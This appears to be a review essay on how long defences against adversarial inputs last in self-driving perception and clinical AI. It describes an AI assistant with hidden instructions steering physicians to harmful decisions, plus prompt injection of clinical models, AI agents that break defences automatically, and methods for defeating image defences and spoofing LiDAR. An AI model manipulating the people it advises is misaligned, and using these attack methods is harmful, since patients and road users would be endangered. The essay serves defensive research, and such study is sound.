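# How long defences against adversarial inputs last in autonomous vehicles and clinical decision support

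## What would it mean for a defence to last?

An adversarial input is one deliberately altered or placed to make an AI system misread it. Researchers had shown by 2004 that spam filters were vulnerable to such inputs, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for creating them against neural networks, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the reference work on the subject from the US standards institute NIST.

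Autonomous vehicles use neural networks to identify what is on the road. Clinical decision-support systems use them to read scans, heart traces and patient records, and to give clinicians a finding or recommendation. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences for both, and many did well in the tests their inventors ran. Durability, a separate property, is how much of that measured protection remains after attackers, their goals or the protected system change.

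The standard road example is a stop sign that a classifier reads as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still recognise it and stop. Researchers have made a classifier misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Adversarial changes to medical images are usually invisible. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that changes as small as 0.004 cut the accuracy of image classifiers to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in this work, 0.004 is about one grey level out of 256.

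Suppose a model f gives the correct answer y for an input x. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from y or equals a particular wrong answer the attacker wants. On the scan, ε is tiny and applies to every pixel. On the stop sign, the change can be obvious, but it has to stay on the sign's surface and keep working as the car gets closer and the light shifts.

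### Where an attacker can act

The textbook driving system is a chain of stages that starts with cameras, radar and LiDAR. LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and it produces a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. A detector finds objects in each frame and gives each one a position, a label and a confidence score. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames. A planner predicts where everything is going and picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, which Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call a "critical trust assumption" in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a review).

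Outsiders mostly attack the front of this chain. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in an earlier *SoK*, separate attacks that change the surroundings, such as a sticker or an oddly shaped object, from attacks on the sensor itself, such as false laser returns, fake satellite signals or light shone into a camera. Each of these routes is a channel. A few attackers break into the vehicle's computers instead, which is closer to ordinary hacking.

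The tracker and planner are harder to reach, because an attacker has to introduce an error at the start of the pipeline that survives the later stages. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a *SoK* of 121 papers, trace this process for a phantom car created by false laser returns. A phantom right in front of the bumper should trigger hard braking, but faking an object within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. A phantom further away is easier to fake, and if it persists over many frames, the tracker may accept it and the prediction step may place it in the car's path, so the car brakes anyway. Later stages can therefore correct a bad detection or make it worse, so an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended effect) means little unless we know whether the attacks fooled a model, the whole driving system, or a vehicle on a road. Newer designs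 may also filter errors less well. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe a trend towards single networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands.

In a clinical system, a scanner, a set of electrodes or a patient's phone produces the data. The hospital stores the data, with images in an archive and text in the patient's record. A model processes the stored data and returns a label, a score or a paragraph of advice, and a clinician decides what to do.

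The attacker may be the patient when data is collected. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a *SoK* on healthcare AI, point out that telemedicine lets patients supply some of their own data, and that a patient might want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a waiting list for surgery. Anyone who gets into the hospital's network can reach the archive, and old operating systems with known vulnerabilities are still common there. Language models can also be attacked through the text they read, which other people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists manipulated prompts and compromised retrieval sources (documents that the system looks up) alongside altered inputs. This is usually called prompt injection, in which the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction or as trusted evidence.

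That leaves the clinician as the last check, which may be weaker than hospitals assume. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant with hidden instructions to steer them towards harmful choices in one condition and correct ones in the other. Physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of the targeted decision points with the hostile version and at 2% with the helpful one. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Giving the model hostile instructions is a much stronger intervention than altering a scan, but the result is still evidence against relying on doctors to catch the software's errors.

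### What a defence can be

Defences attach to the same two chains, and they fall into six rough families:

- Hardened models: the developer trains the model on attacked examples (adversarial training), or builds it so that a proof rules out any change of output within a stated set of input changes (a certified defence).
- Input cleaning: software blurs, compresses or redraws the input before the model gets it, in the hope of wiping out the attacker's pattern.
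- Detectors: a separate program flags inputs that look tampered with.
- Physical sensor protection: a LiDAR can vary the moments at which it fires (timing randomisation) or mark its own pulses so that the receiver can reject others (pulse fingerprinting).
- Cross-checks: the system combines several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion), or tests whether sensors, moments and physical rules agree (a consistency check).
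- Limits on what the system may do: a clinical assistant can draft an order but not place it, or a car drops to a cautious mode when something looks wrong.

### Whom the defence was up against

A claim that a defence works is incomplete without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal is the wrong output the attacker wants. Access is what the attacker can touch or query, and budget is how much they can change the input, how many times they can try and how much money they can spend. A patient who photographs her own skin controls one image completely but may get only one try, while a dishonest clinician can run many cases through the hospital's system. Neither is likely to know how the model works inside. Money could well be the motive. Chang and colleagues cite a US healthcare fraud prosecution with 193 defendants and $1.6 billion in losses.

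Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can compute which input changes harm its performance most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has two main options. One is to query the system and adjust the attack based on its responses; Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is transfer, where the attacker builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. Evaluators run white-box tests to measure the worst case, even though few criminals have a carmaker's files.

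How long a defence lasts depends most on whether the attacker knows about it. A fixed attack predates the defence or ignores it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the assumption it rests on. Much current work still tests only fixed attacks. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for false signals injected into the vision of driving systems, and reports promising results in simulation against attackers who did not know about the detector. The paper argues that evading it would take very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid real-world interference. That may well be right, but the paper does not test it.

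Some invented numbers show how much can hang on this. Suppose an attack fools an undefended sign classifier on 90% of images. Defence A blurs each image first. The old attack relied on a fine pattern, the blur destroys it, and attack success drops to 10%. Then an attacker who knows about the blur includes it in the search, finds a coarser pattern that survives it, and gets back up to 75%. Defence B is a hardened model that looks mediocre from the start. To compare them, divide the protection left after the change by the protection measured before it:

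durability = (success with no defence − success after the change) ÷ (success with no defence − success before the change)

| Invented example, model level | No defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A (blur) | 90% | 10% | 75% | 15 ÷ 80 = 19% |
| Defence B (hardened model) | 90% | 45% | 50% | 40 ÷ 45 = 89% |

Anyone who ran only the fixed attack would choose A. The ratio has to be read alongside the absolute figures, because a defence that cuts attack success from 90% to 88% and holds it there scores 100% but is useless. The adaptive column shows only what one attacker managed, and a more skilled one may do better later. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group of researchers took 13 published defences and got round all of them. Only a certified defence limits how well any attacker can do, and only for the changes its proof covers.

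### Four kinds of change

Defence A lost most of its protection to a better attack of the same kind. The attacker kept the same goal and channel, but searched harder or with more knowledge. Researchers understand this kind of change best, and "adaptive attack" usually refers only to it.

Attackers can also change their goal. A defence that stops people from hiding a stop sign may do nothing against someone who wants the car to misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same cleaning filters on both tasks, using a common sign detector and the distance model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product. Against one simple white-box method, a median blur raised the sign detector's accuracy score from about 73% to 85%. Against the same method aimed at distance,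 it reduced the average error for cars within 20 metres only from 18.3 metres to 17.6. Randomly resizing or padding the image cut that error to 4.6 metres, but for cars 60 to 80 metres away it left an average error of about 22 metres, while the undefended model under attack was off by less than 5. The two tasks use different models and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's goal, but it is enough to show that a defence's good score on signs is little evidence that it will protect distance estimates.

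An attacker can also respond to a defence by switching to another channel or goal, which is called displacement. Cleaning images does not stop a false laser pulse, and a hospital that authenticates every scan still has free text in its records that an attacker could target. The value of a defence therefore depends partly on which other routes of attack remain open.

The last kind of change needs no attacker. The carmaker ships a software update, the next model year has a different LiDAR, the hospital replaces a scanner, or a second hospital with other patients installs the same product. A detector that learned what normal inputs looked like before the change may now receive different ones, so someone has to measure its protection again, including the no-defence baseline. Such a change can also help the defender, because an attack tuned to last year's sensor may fail on the new one.

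### What the evidence consists of

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory attacks on research models. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues gathered 237 papers up to May 2025. Of these, 115 are about defences, and only 33 of those concern autonomous systems; the rest come from general computer vision. Chang and colleagues found 101 clinical security papers published over ten years, with 41.1% of the research on diagnosis from images and 2% on predicting disease risk. Hospitals therefore have very little evidence about how well a defence works for a risk score.

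Almost no studies follow one defence through years of updates and new attacks, so most claims about how long defences last, optimistic or not, are inferences from tests at a single point in time. Shen and colleagues reviewed driving papers from roughly 2017 to 2021 and found that three of the eight defence papers had tried any form of adaptive attack, and that about a quarter of all the papers measured effects beyond a single component. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies up to 2025 and still listed limited real-world testing and "short-term evaluation bias" among the gaps.

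Product tests are rare, and their results can contradict expectations. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods for hiding signs on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although one attack worked every time on a particular function. Only two of the six earlier works it lists had tested a commercial car, each using a single model. Manufacturers presumably know more than they publish, but their results would be hard to compare, because professionals who took part in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complained that companies use different security criteria, which prevents objective comparison of systems.

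There is no well-documented malicious use of an adversarial input against a vehicle on the road or a clinical system in service. The prominent real-world cases in Vassilev and colleagues come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware. They are still instructive because the attackers used crude methods. People wore masks and wigs to get past identity checks, and the phishing pages that evaded detection used cropping and blurring, where a researcher would have used optimisation.

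The interference reported on roads and in hospitals is simpler. Herger (2026) complains in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that people jump in front of robotaxis to test them. Radiology departments worry about ransomware, the subject of Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). One recent intrusion did involve medical AI software. According to Amazon's account, in Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026), attackers broke into university servers through a tool for labelling medical images. They used an ordinary software flaw and did not cause a model to misread anything.

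The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety. A successful attack on a scan would look like a missed diagnosis, and a hospital with no reason to suspect tampering would probably record it as one. But the absence does mean that every durability figure in either field comes from researchers playing the attacker, and so reflects their patience and goals.

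## Which software defences survive an attacker who studies them?

Defensive distillation, the best-known early defence for neural networks, lasted about a year after Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015. A developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce its output probabilities, using a setting called temperature to soften those probabilities during training. Turning the temperature back down afterwards pushes the second network's probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. Most white-box attacks compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's error fastest. When the output is almost exactly 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. On one test network, the defence cut attack success from 95% to under 0.5%.

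Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then computed the gradient from the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The gradient had not vanished there, and their attacks worked 100% of the time. Distillation had blocked the existing attack method but left the network about as easy to fool as an ordinary one.

### Why hiding the gradient gives short-lived protection

Some defences hide the gradient an attacker would use, which researchers call gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found it in many defences and published general ways round it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For example, a defence might compress each image before it reaches the classifier. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the compression as normal but, when calculating the gradient, treats it as a step that changes nothing. This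 is nearly true, since a compressed photo looks much like the original, so the approximate gradient is usually good enough. If the defence instead adds randomness, so that the gradient changes on every run, the attacker averages it over many runs. Both methods can be reused against the next defence with little extra work, so one insight can defeat a whole class of defences.

Attacks that work by querying the model need no gradient, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods alone break many published defences. It counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Attack papers now tend to break several defences at once. The 2018 paper broke eight, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Florian Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) broke the thirteen mentioned in the previous section. The designers of those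 thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks and concluded that the defences held, which is a reason to discount any adaptive test run by a defence's own designers.

The same thing still happens to defences that clean the input. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several such defences alongside their own. The attacker put an adversarial patch, a printed-looking pattern, on a three-dimensional object that a model had to classify. Without a defence, both the fixed and the adaptive attack succeeded every time, which makes the durability ratio easy to calculate.

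| Defence, object classification (model level) | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | recompresses the image | 99.5% | 100% | none to lose |
| LGS | smooths areas of sharp contrast | 18.4% | 93.5% | 8% |
| PAD | locates and removes patches | 25.3% | 90.5% | 13% |
| PatchZero | blanks out suspicious pixels | 5.3% | 80.7% | 20% |
| DOA | adversarial training on patches | 6.6% | 59.8% | 43% |
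| SAC | finds the patch, completes its outline, removes it | 10.3% | 57.0% | 48% |
| DIFFender | cleans the image with a diffusion model | 20.6% | 45.1% | 69% |

PatchZero looks the best of these against the fixed attack, but it keeps only a fifth of its protection against an attacker who adapts to it. DIFFender keeps more, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by eight points. Some of its 69% may be due to a weak attack, since attacking it properly means computing gradients through many steps of image generation. DOA differs from the others because it hides nothing and belongs to a family with a much better record.

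### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The developer looks for model settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the change δ, within the limit ε, that increases L most on this image. In the outer "min", the developer chooses settings that keep L low even on those worst cases.

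The developer takes a batch of images and computes the gradient for each. A small step in that direction makes the image harder to classify, and if the total change exceeds ε, the software reduces it to that limit. After about ten such steps, a method called projected gradient descent, the image is close to the hardest version the limit allows, and the developer updates the model to classify it correctly. The attack then starts again on the next batch, against the slightly changed model. Training is slow because every update needs about ten extra gradient computations.

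The protection lasts because it doesn't depend on a secret. An attacker with the full model can run the same search the developer ran, perhaps for longer or from a better starting point, and will find cases that are somewhat worse but usually not radically different. If the developer's search was weak or narrow, though, the attacker's can be much better, which may be what happened to DOA.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, and by more than most papers suggest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. Thirty of them classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and face an attacker who can change every colour value by up to 4/255. These averaged 73.1% on clean images, 8.5 points below the same architectures after normal training. That raises the error rate on ordinary photos from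 about 18% to 27%, whether or not anyone attacks the model. Under attack they averaged 46.7%, where an undefended model would score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes that people have worked on for years, the most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images but still only 75.3% under attack, with a change limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on clean images as much on the road, where a developer can train for a narrower threat. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, on stop signs carrying adversarial patches. Its accuracy score on clean images fell only from 0.562 to 0.539, while the success rate of one strong patch attack on stop signs fell from 72.8% to 19.0%.

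The same detector did much worse when the patch was on something other than a stop sign. On cars, the defence cut attack success only from 91.3% to 61.4%. On people, attack success barely fell for a rectangular patch, from 68.5% to 67.6%, and rose for a square one, from 58.7% to 64.6%. Nothing in the formula makes the model robust to a change that the inner search never tried. All these patches came from attacks on the undefended detector, so an attacker who studied the hardened one might succeed more than 19% of the time even on stop signs.

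### Updating a robust model when a new attack appears

The obvious remedy is to add each new attack to the training as it appears, which developers of both road and medical models could in principle do. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal precisely. A developer releases a model whose worst-case loss on the attacks known so far is within a strict limit. When a new attack becomes known, the loss may rise to a looser limit for a grace period Δt. After that, an updated model must meet the strict limit on the new attack and all the old ones.

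The old ones are the hard part. Fine-tuning on the newcomer alone erodes the earlier protection. Retraining from scratch on everything avoids this, but takes long enough to stretch the grace period. Dai and colleagues looked for a middle way by asking what makes a model robust to one attack and not to another. Let h(x) be the raw scores the model gives image x, and take two attacks of different kinds. They prove that, with high probability,

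loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M × average of (largest shift in h under attack 1 + largest shift in h under attack 2) + D

M measures how sharply the loss responds to the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If the scores hardly move under either attack, the two attacks must do similar damage. So the training adds a penalty for how far the worst attacked image moves the scores, at the start and at every update.

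A developer can compute the penalty only for attacks already on the list, so the bound gives no firm guarantee against an attack nobody has thought of. The evidence for those attacks has to come from experiments, which are fairly encouraging. When three kinds of attack were introduced in turn (a limit on total pixel change, a slight warping of the image, and a shift of its colours), the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the three by 5.48%. Using it during updates produced gains of up to 7.85% across more than 100 combinations of attacks. Each update took ten passes through the data, compared with a hundred for the first training. The experiments used small images or a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which are very different from the conditions in a car or a hospital.

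Other groups have found the same trade-off. *SHIELD* (2025) observes that defences that adapt during use handle new attacks but neglect earlier ones. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) uses several specialised sub-networks and routes each input among them, on the grounds that a single model trained on mixed data may fail when the attacks are very different.

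All of this work measures time from when the defender learns of an attack. This works when academics find attacks and publish them. If someone keeps an attack private, the measurement never starts, and the grace period lasts as long as they can keep the attack secret.

### What a proof covers

A certified defence should end the chase, at least for the changes its proof covers. Randomised smoothing is the version that works on almost any network. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that no change smaller than a radius R can alter that answer, where

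R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, pB is the share for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof rests on overlap. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies around it shifts too, but the two clouds still mostly coincide, so the vote can change only by an amount that one can calculate. What the network does inside makes no difference, and neither does how clever the attacker is. (The software estimates the shares from a sample, so strictly the guarantee holds with a chosen high confidence.)

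If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

R is a distance over the whole image, calculated by squaring the change in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by the same amount c gives a distance of about 388 × c, so the proof covers c up to 0.64/388, or about 0.00165. That is 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The changes of 0.004 that defeated the cancer-imaging classifiers in the previous section are well above this limit.

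The radius is also too small to cover large changes concentrated in a small area. Switching a single colour value of a single pixel from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1, which exceeds 0.64. A sticker covering 5% of the image would have to stay within two grey levels of whatever it covers, which is too faint for a real sticker. A developer can raise σ to get a larger radius, but the noise then obscures more of the image and accuracy falls.

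Stickers need a different kind of proof, which assumes that the attacker can change only a limited area of the image but can do anything within it. The usual method covers part of the image, runs the detector, then moves the cover and repeats until every place a sticker could be has been covered at least once. If the sticker is small enough, it is completely hidden in at least one run, and the software keeps what the detector found in that run. The proof fails if the sticker is larger than the assumed size, or if the detector can't recognise an object once the cover hides part of it.

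Wu and colleagues tested one such defence, ObjectSeeker, against their patches. It slightly reduced attack success on people (from 68.5% to 52.4% for the rectangular patch) and stop signs (from 72.8% to 65.1%), but made no difference for one of the two patches on cars. They attributed this to patches that overlap the object. The theorem still holds, but it didn't apply to most of what the detector processed.

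ObjectSeeker also took 96.6 times as long as the plain detector. Wu and colleagues used a small in-vehicle computer that runs plain YOLO at about 67 frames a second. At that ratio, ObjectSeeker would take roughly 1.4 seconds per frame on it, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. *ARES*, a framework for running certified detectors in vehicles, tries to work around the delay by defaulting to a fast, less secure mode. The guarantee then holds only while the slow mode is on, so an attacker has good reason to target whatever triggers the switch.

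*Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, notes that proving robustness to pixel changes does not protect a system's other channels, and that an attacker needs only one. Even for pixels, the sets of changes that certificates cover are small compared with what people can do to a road sign, or take a lot of computation to certify.

### Detectors that change every frame

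AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, builds new detectors for every camera frame to avoid giving attackers a fixed target. A HyperNetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns random noise into a small correction to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. The same noise sets a pattern for shuffling pixels within small blocks of the image, and training makes each generated detector work on its own shuffled version. With ten detectors running, a patch that hides a stop sign from one tends not to hide it from the others.

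AdROD then filters the detections from its ten detectors, since accepting them all would introduce many false objects. It keeps high-confidence detections, as well as low-confidence ones where the detectors' outputs differ sharply, because attacked objects tend to produce differing outputs while ordinary false alarms tend to produce similar ones. Finally, it merges the result with the plain detector's output.

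Athalye and colleagues learned to average away randomness, so the design works only if the generated detectors really differ. When every detection counts, changing the weights alone lowers attack success from 72.8% to 61.3%, shuffling pixels alone lowers it to 49.8%, and doing both lowers it to 19.5%. Shuffling pixels without retraining the detector raises it to 83.4%.

Wu and colleagues then attacked their own system. The attacker in these tests could have everything except the random noise drawn at run time, including the generator itself, and could therefore produce sample detectors at will and design one patch against all of them. The best such patch succeeded 25.7% of the time. By the ratio from the previous section:

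durability = (72.8 − 25.7) ÷ (72.8 − 19.5) = 88%

A further attack was also designed to keep the detectors in agreement, so that the disagreement rule would miss the object, but it did no better.

That is a good score, but some details look odd. An attacker who designed the patch against ten sample detectors did worse than one who used two, and full knowledge of the system worked no better than partial knowledge. The patches made with ten samples fooled even the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain that the search is harder because one patch has to hide the sign from more detectors at once. That may be right, but a search that got stuck would produce the same pattern, and more information should not leave a competent attacker worse off. A patient outsider might well get past 25.7%, though probably not back to 72.8%.

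Changing the camera seems to have weakened AdROD more than changing the attack did. In the team's own outdoor test, with a printed patch on a real stop sign, the average attack success rate against AdROD was 2.5%. In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where a wider lens made the sign look smaller, the rate was 22% for one patch and 31% for the other, compared with 72% and 76% with no defence. The distances and conditions also differed, so the camera may not explain the whole increase. In both tests the patches targeted the undefended detector.

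In a driving simulator, cars running AdROD never missed the attacked stop sign at speeds up to 40 km/h, while the undefended car missed it more often as speed rose. But running ten detectors takes about thirteen times as long as running one, which slows the in-vehicle computer to 5.4 frames a second. A lighter version runs the plain detector at 68.7 frames a second and runs the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It averages 13.9 frames a second under attack, and it occasionally missed a sign at 40 km/h because the car had too few frames to notice the loss. If the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, there is no earlier track to lose, so the extra detectors never start. Wu and colleagues think such continuous suppression is hard to achieve in practice, and suggest running the full set occasionally to guard against it.

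### Cameras that move

Yang and colleagues' defence, REIN-EAD, moves the camera instead of changing the model. It makes an initial prediction about an object, moves the camera to the viewpoint it estimates will be most informative, and combines the new view with the earlier ones, for up to 16 steps. A patch that fools the model from the front may be less effective from the side, while the object's real shape gives consistent evidence from every angle.

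A moving camera is not enough on its own; the system must also choose its views and combine them well. In face recognition, where the attacker wore adversarial glasses or a similar patch to pass as someone else, an attack designed for many viewpoints succeeded 77% of the time against a camera that moved at random. The full system cut this to 7%.

Adaptive attacks on this defence are difficult to test because the attacker has to compute a gradient through every movement and every view. Yang and colleagues tried several shortcuts, such as averaging over all the movements the camera might make, or keeping the camera still by attacking the part that chooses its movements. On faces, the best of these succeeded 4% of the time when impersonating someone and 8% when hiding an identity. On the object classification task in the table above, the adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time, compared with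 3% for the fixed attack. This gives the defence a durability of 73%, the best in the comparison, though only just ahead of DIFFender.

Nobody has yet tested REIN-EAD against the direct attack, which runs the full gradient through all 16 of its steps. Yang and colleagues did this for four steps of the system's predecessor, but the computation for 16 steps was too large for their graphics card. Part of the measured protection therefore comes from the limits of their hardware in 2025. Someone with a larger machine could run the attack, and nobody knows yet how well the defence would hold up. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got around several ways of hiding a gradient, including long computations.

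REIN-EAD's driving results may overstate how well it would protect a real car. In the CARLA simulator, four attacks using patches on parked vehicles cut an undefended detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%. With REIN-EAD, it stayed at about 82% under all four. However, none of the attacks was adaptive, and the camera could swing up to 60 degrees to either side of the vehicle and look down on it from up to 35 degrees. A drone could move that way, but a car in its lane gets only the views the road provides, and it would have to decide whether to brake long before it could drive round the obstacle for a better look. A fairer test would limit the camera to the views of a normal approach.

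REIN-EAD also fails when the patch covers the part of an object that identifies it. In one case, it classified a green doll with a patch over its face as broccoli from every angle.

### When attacks become cheap to design

Attacks on image defences have always been easy to run. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple algorithms broke these defences far more effectively than any human could by hand. Adapting an attack to each defence was harder, because an expert had to read the paper, work out what the defence relied on and change the code. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody could automate this step.

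By 2025, language models could do some of the work of studying and breaking defences. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the description and code of a defence and asked for images that beat it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of 51 implementations taken from real research code. Most of the difficulty came from the messiness of the real code, such as missing documentation and odd design choices. The earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported a best result of 21% on the real implementations.

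Attacks on several of the defences in the test had already been published, so a model might have seen them in training, though giving the agents the attack paper made little difference. Some of the implementations may also be weaker than the original defences, so breaking one doesn't always prove that the original can be broken.

More important, the 37% figure is out of date. The best single model on the real defences was Claude Opus 4, with 30%, and it is now several generations old. No rerun with 2026 models seems to have been published, but AI systems have improved greatly at related tasks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented algorithms for attacking language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing software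 exploits on its own, but that engineers with no security training could ask its successor, Mythos Preview, to find a serious flaw in the evening and have a working exploit by morning. Breaking into software differs from fooling a classifier, but both mainly require reading unfamiliar code and trying attacks until one works. The current figure is therefore probably much higher than 37%.

Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied defences with public code, but most would not run after a few hours of work, usually because the software they needed was out of date. Only a few dozen defences have a published break. Many of the others have presumably lasted because no expert thought them worth a week's work, and some because nobody could get their code to run. Agents remove that kind of protection. A gradient-masking defence that might have lasted a year in 2016 could now be broken the day its code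 is published. It would be better for its designers to run the agents before publication and find the break themselves.

Cheap attack design matters less when adversarial training faces the kind of change it trained on, because that attack is already automated and available to everyone. It matters a great deal for changes nobody trained on, because agents can search for new kinds of attack as well as better versions of old ones. Certificates still hold within the small sets they cover. For AdROD and REIN-EAD, an agent could work for a few days, at little cost, on the open questions about searches that get stuck and gradients too large for one graphics card. The answers would be more useful than another round of tests by the defences' designers.

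The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the defence's code, which an attacker outside a carmaker or hospital supplier normally would not. Keeping the code private delays attackers, but the length of the delay depends on how well attacks transfer from public models. The grace period that Dai and colleagues describe is harder to protect. Their updates took ten passes through a small dataset, but a new detector for a car also needs safety testing before anyone installs it, and that testing has not become faster. If new kinds of attack arrive faster than tested updates, a car's model will spend most of its time in use inside the grace period.

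## What happened when LiDAR makers added protection against false laser pulses?

Much of a LiDAR's protection against false pulses is built into the hardware, so changing it means replacing the sensor, whereas a carmaker can retrain an object detector when a new attack appears. LiDAR is also one of the few areas in this field with several published rounds of attack and defence, most of them on commercial products.

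Most of the evidence since 2024 comes from one group at Keio University in Japan, which did much of the work with the University of California, Irvine. The group built the strongest attacks and then several of the defences, which no outside team seems to have tested yet.

### Why a LiDAR accepts other people's light

In a typical LiDAR, each laser pulse has to travel to the object and back, so the distance is

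d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and echo. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that something is 30 metres away. Each measurement gives one point, and the sensor sweeps its laser across the scene to build up the point cloud.

After each pulse, the receiver waits briefly for light to return. It may filter out other wavelengths, but it can't distinguish the sensor's own pulse from another laser's pulse at the same wavelength. If several pulses arrive, the sensor generally keeps one of the strongest. Only a little light returns from a real object because the object scatters it, so a laser pointed straight at the receiver easily outshines the real echo. An attacker can use this to make the sensor report an object that is absent (injection) or miss one that is present (removal).

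The earliest attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, and relaying can only add to that time, so the false points always appeared further away than the attacker's device. To make a false point appear closer than the device, the attacker has to send a pulse before the LiDAR's light reaches it, which requires knowing when the LiDAR will fire.

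False pulses were easy to time against the Velodyne VLP-16 because it fires on a fixed schedule. Anyone who detects one pulse can work out when the next ones will come. Shin and colleagues used this in 2017 to place about 10 false points where they wanted them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) raised the number to 60, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) to 200. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so these attacks also relied on weaknesses in the detection model. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used the same fixed schedule to remove real points. It replaced them with false returns so close to the sensor that the sensor's own software discarded them as unreliable.

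Nearly all of this work used the VLP-16, a LiDAR from 2016. Newer LiDARs already had features that might block false pulses, but nobody had checked whether they did.

### Timing randomisation stops attackers from drawing objects

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied three early Velodyne LiDARs and six newer models released between 2019 and 2021. Their attack device, much better than earlier ones, injected more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16. Each point landed within about 10 centimetres of its intended position, although the whole pattern also shifted by about 35 centimetres from frame to frame. That is enough to draw a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

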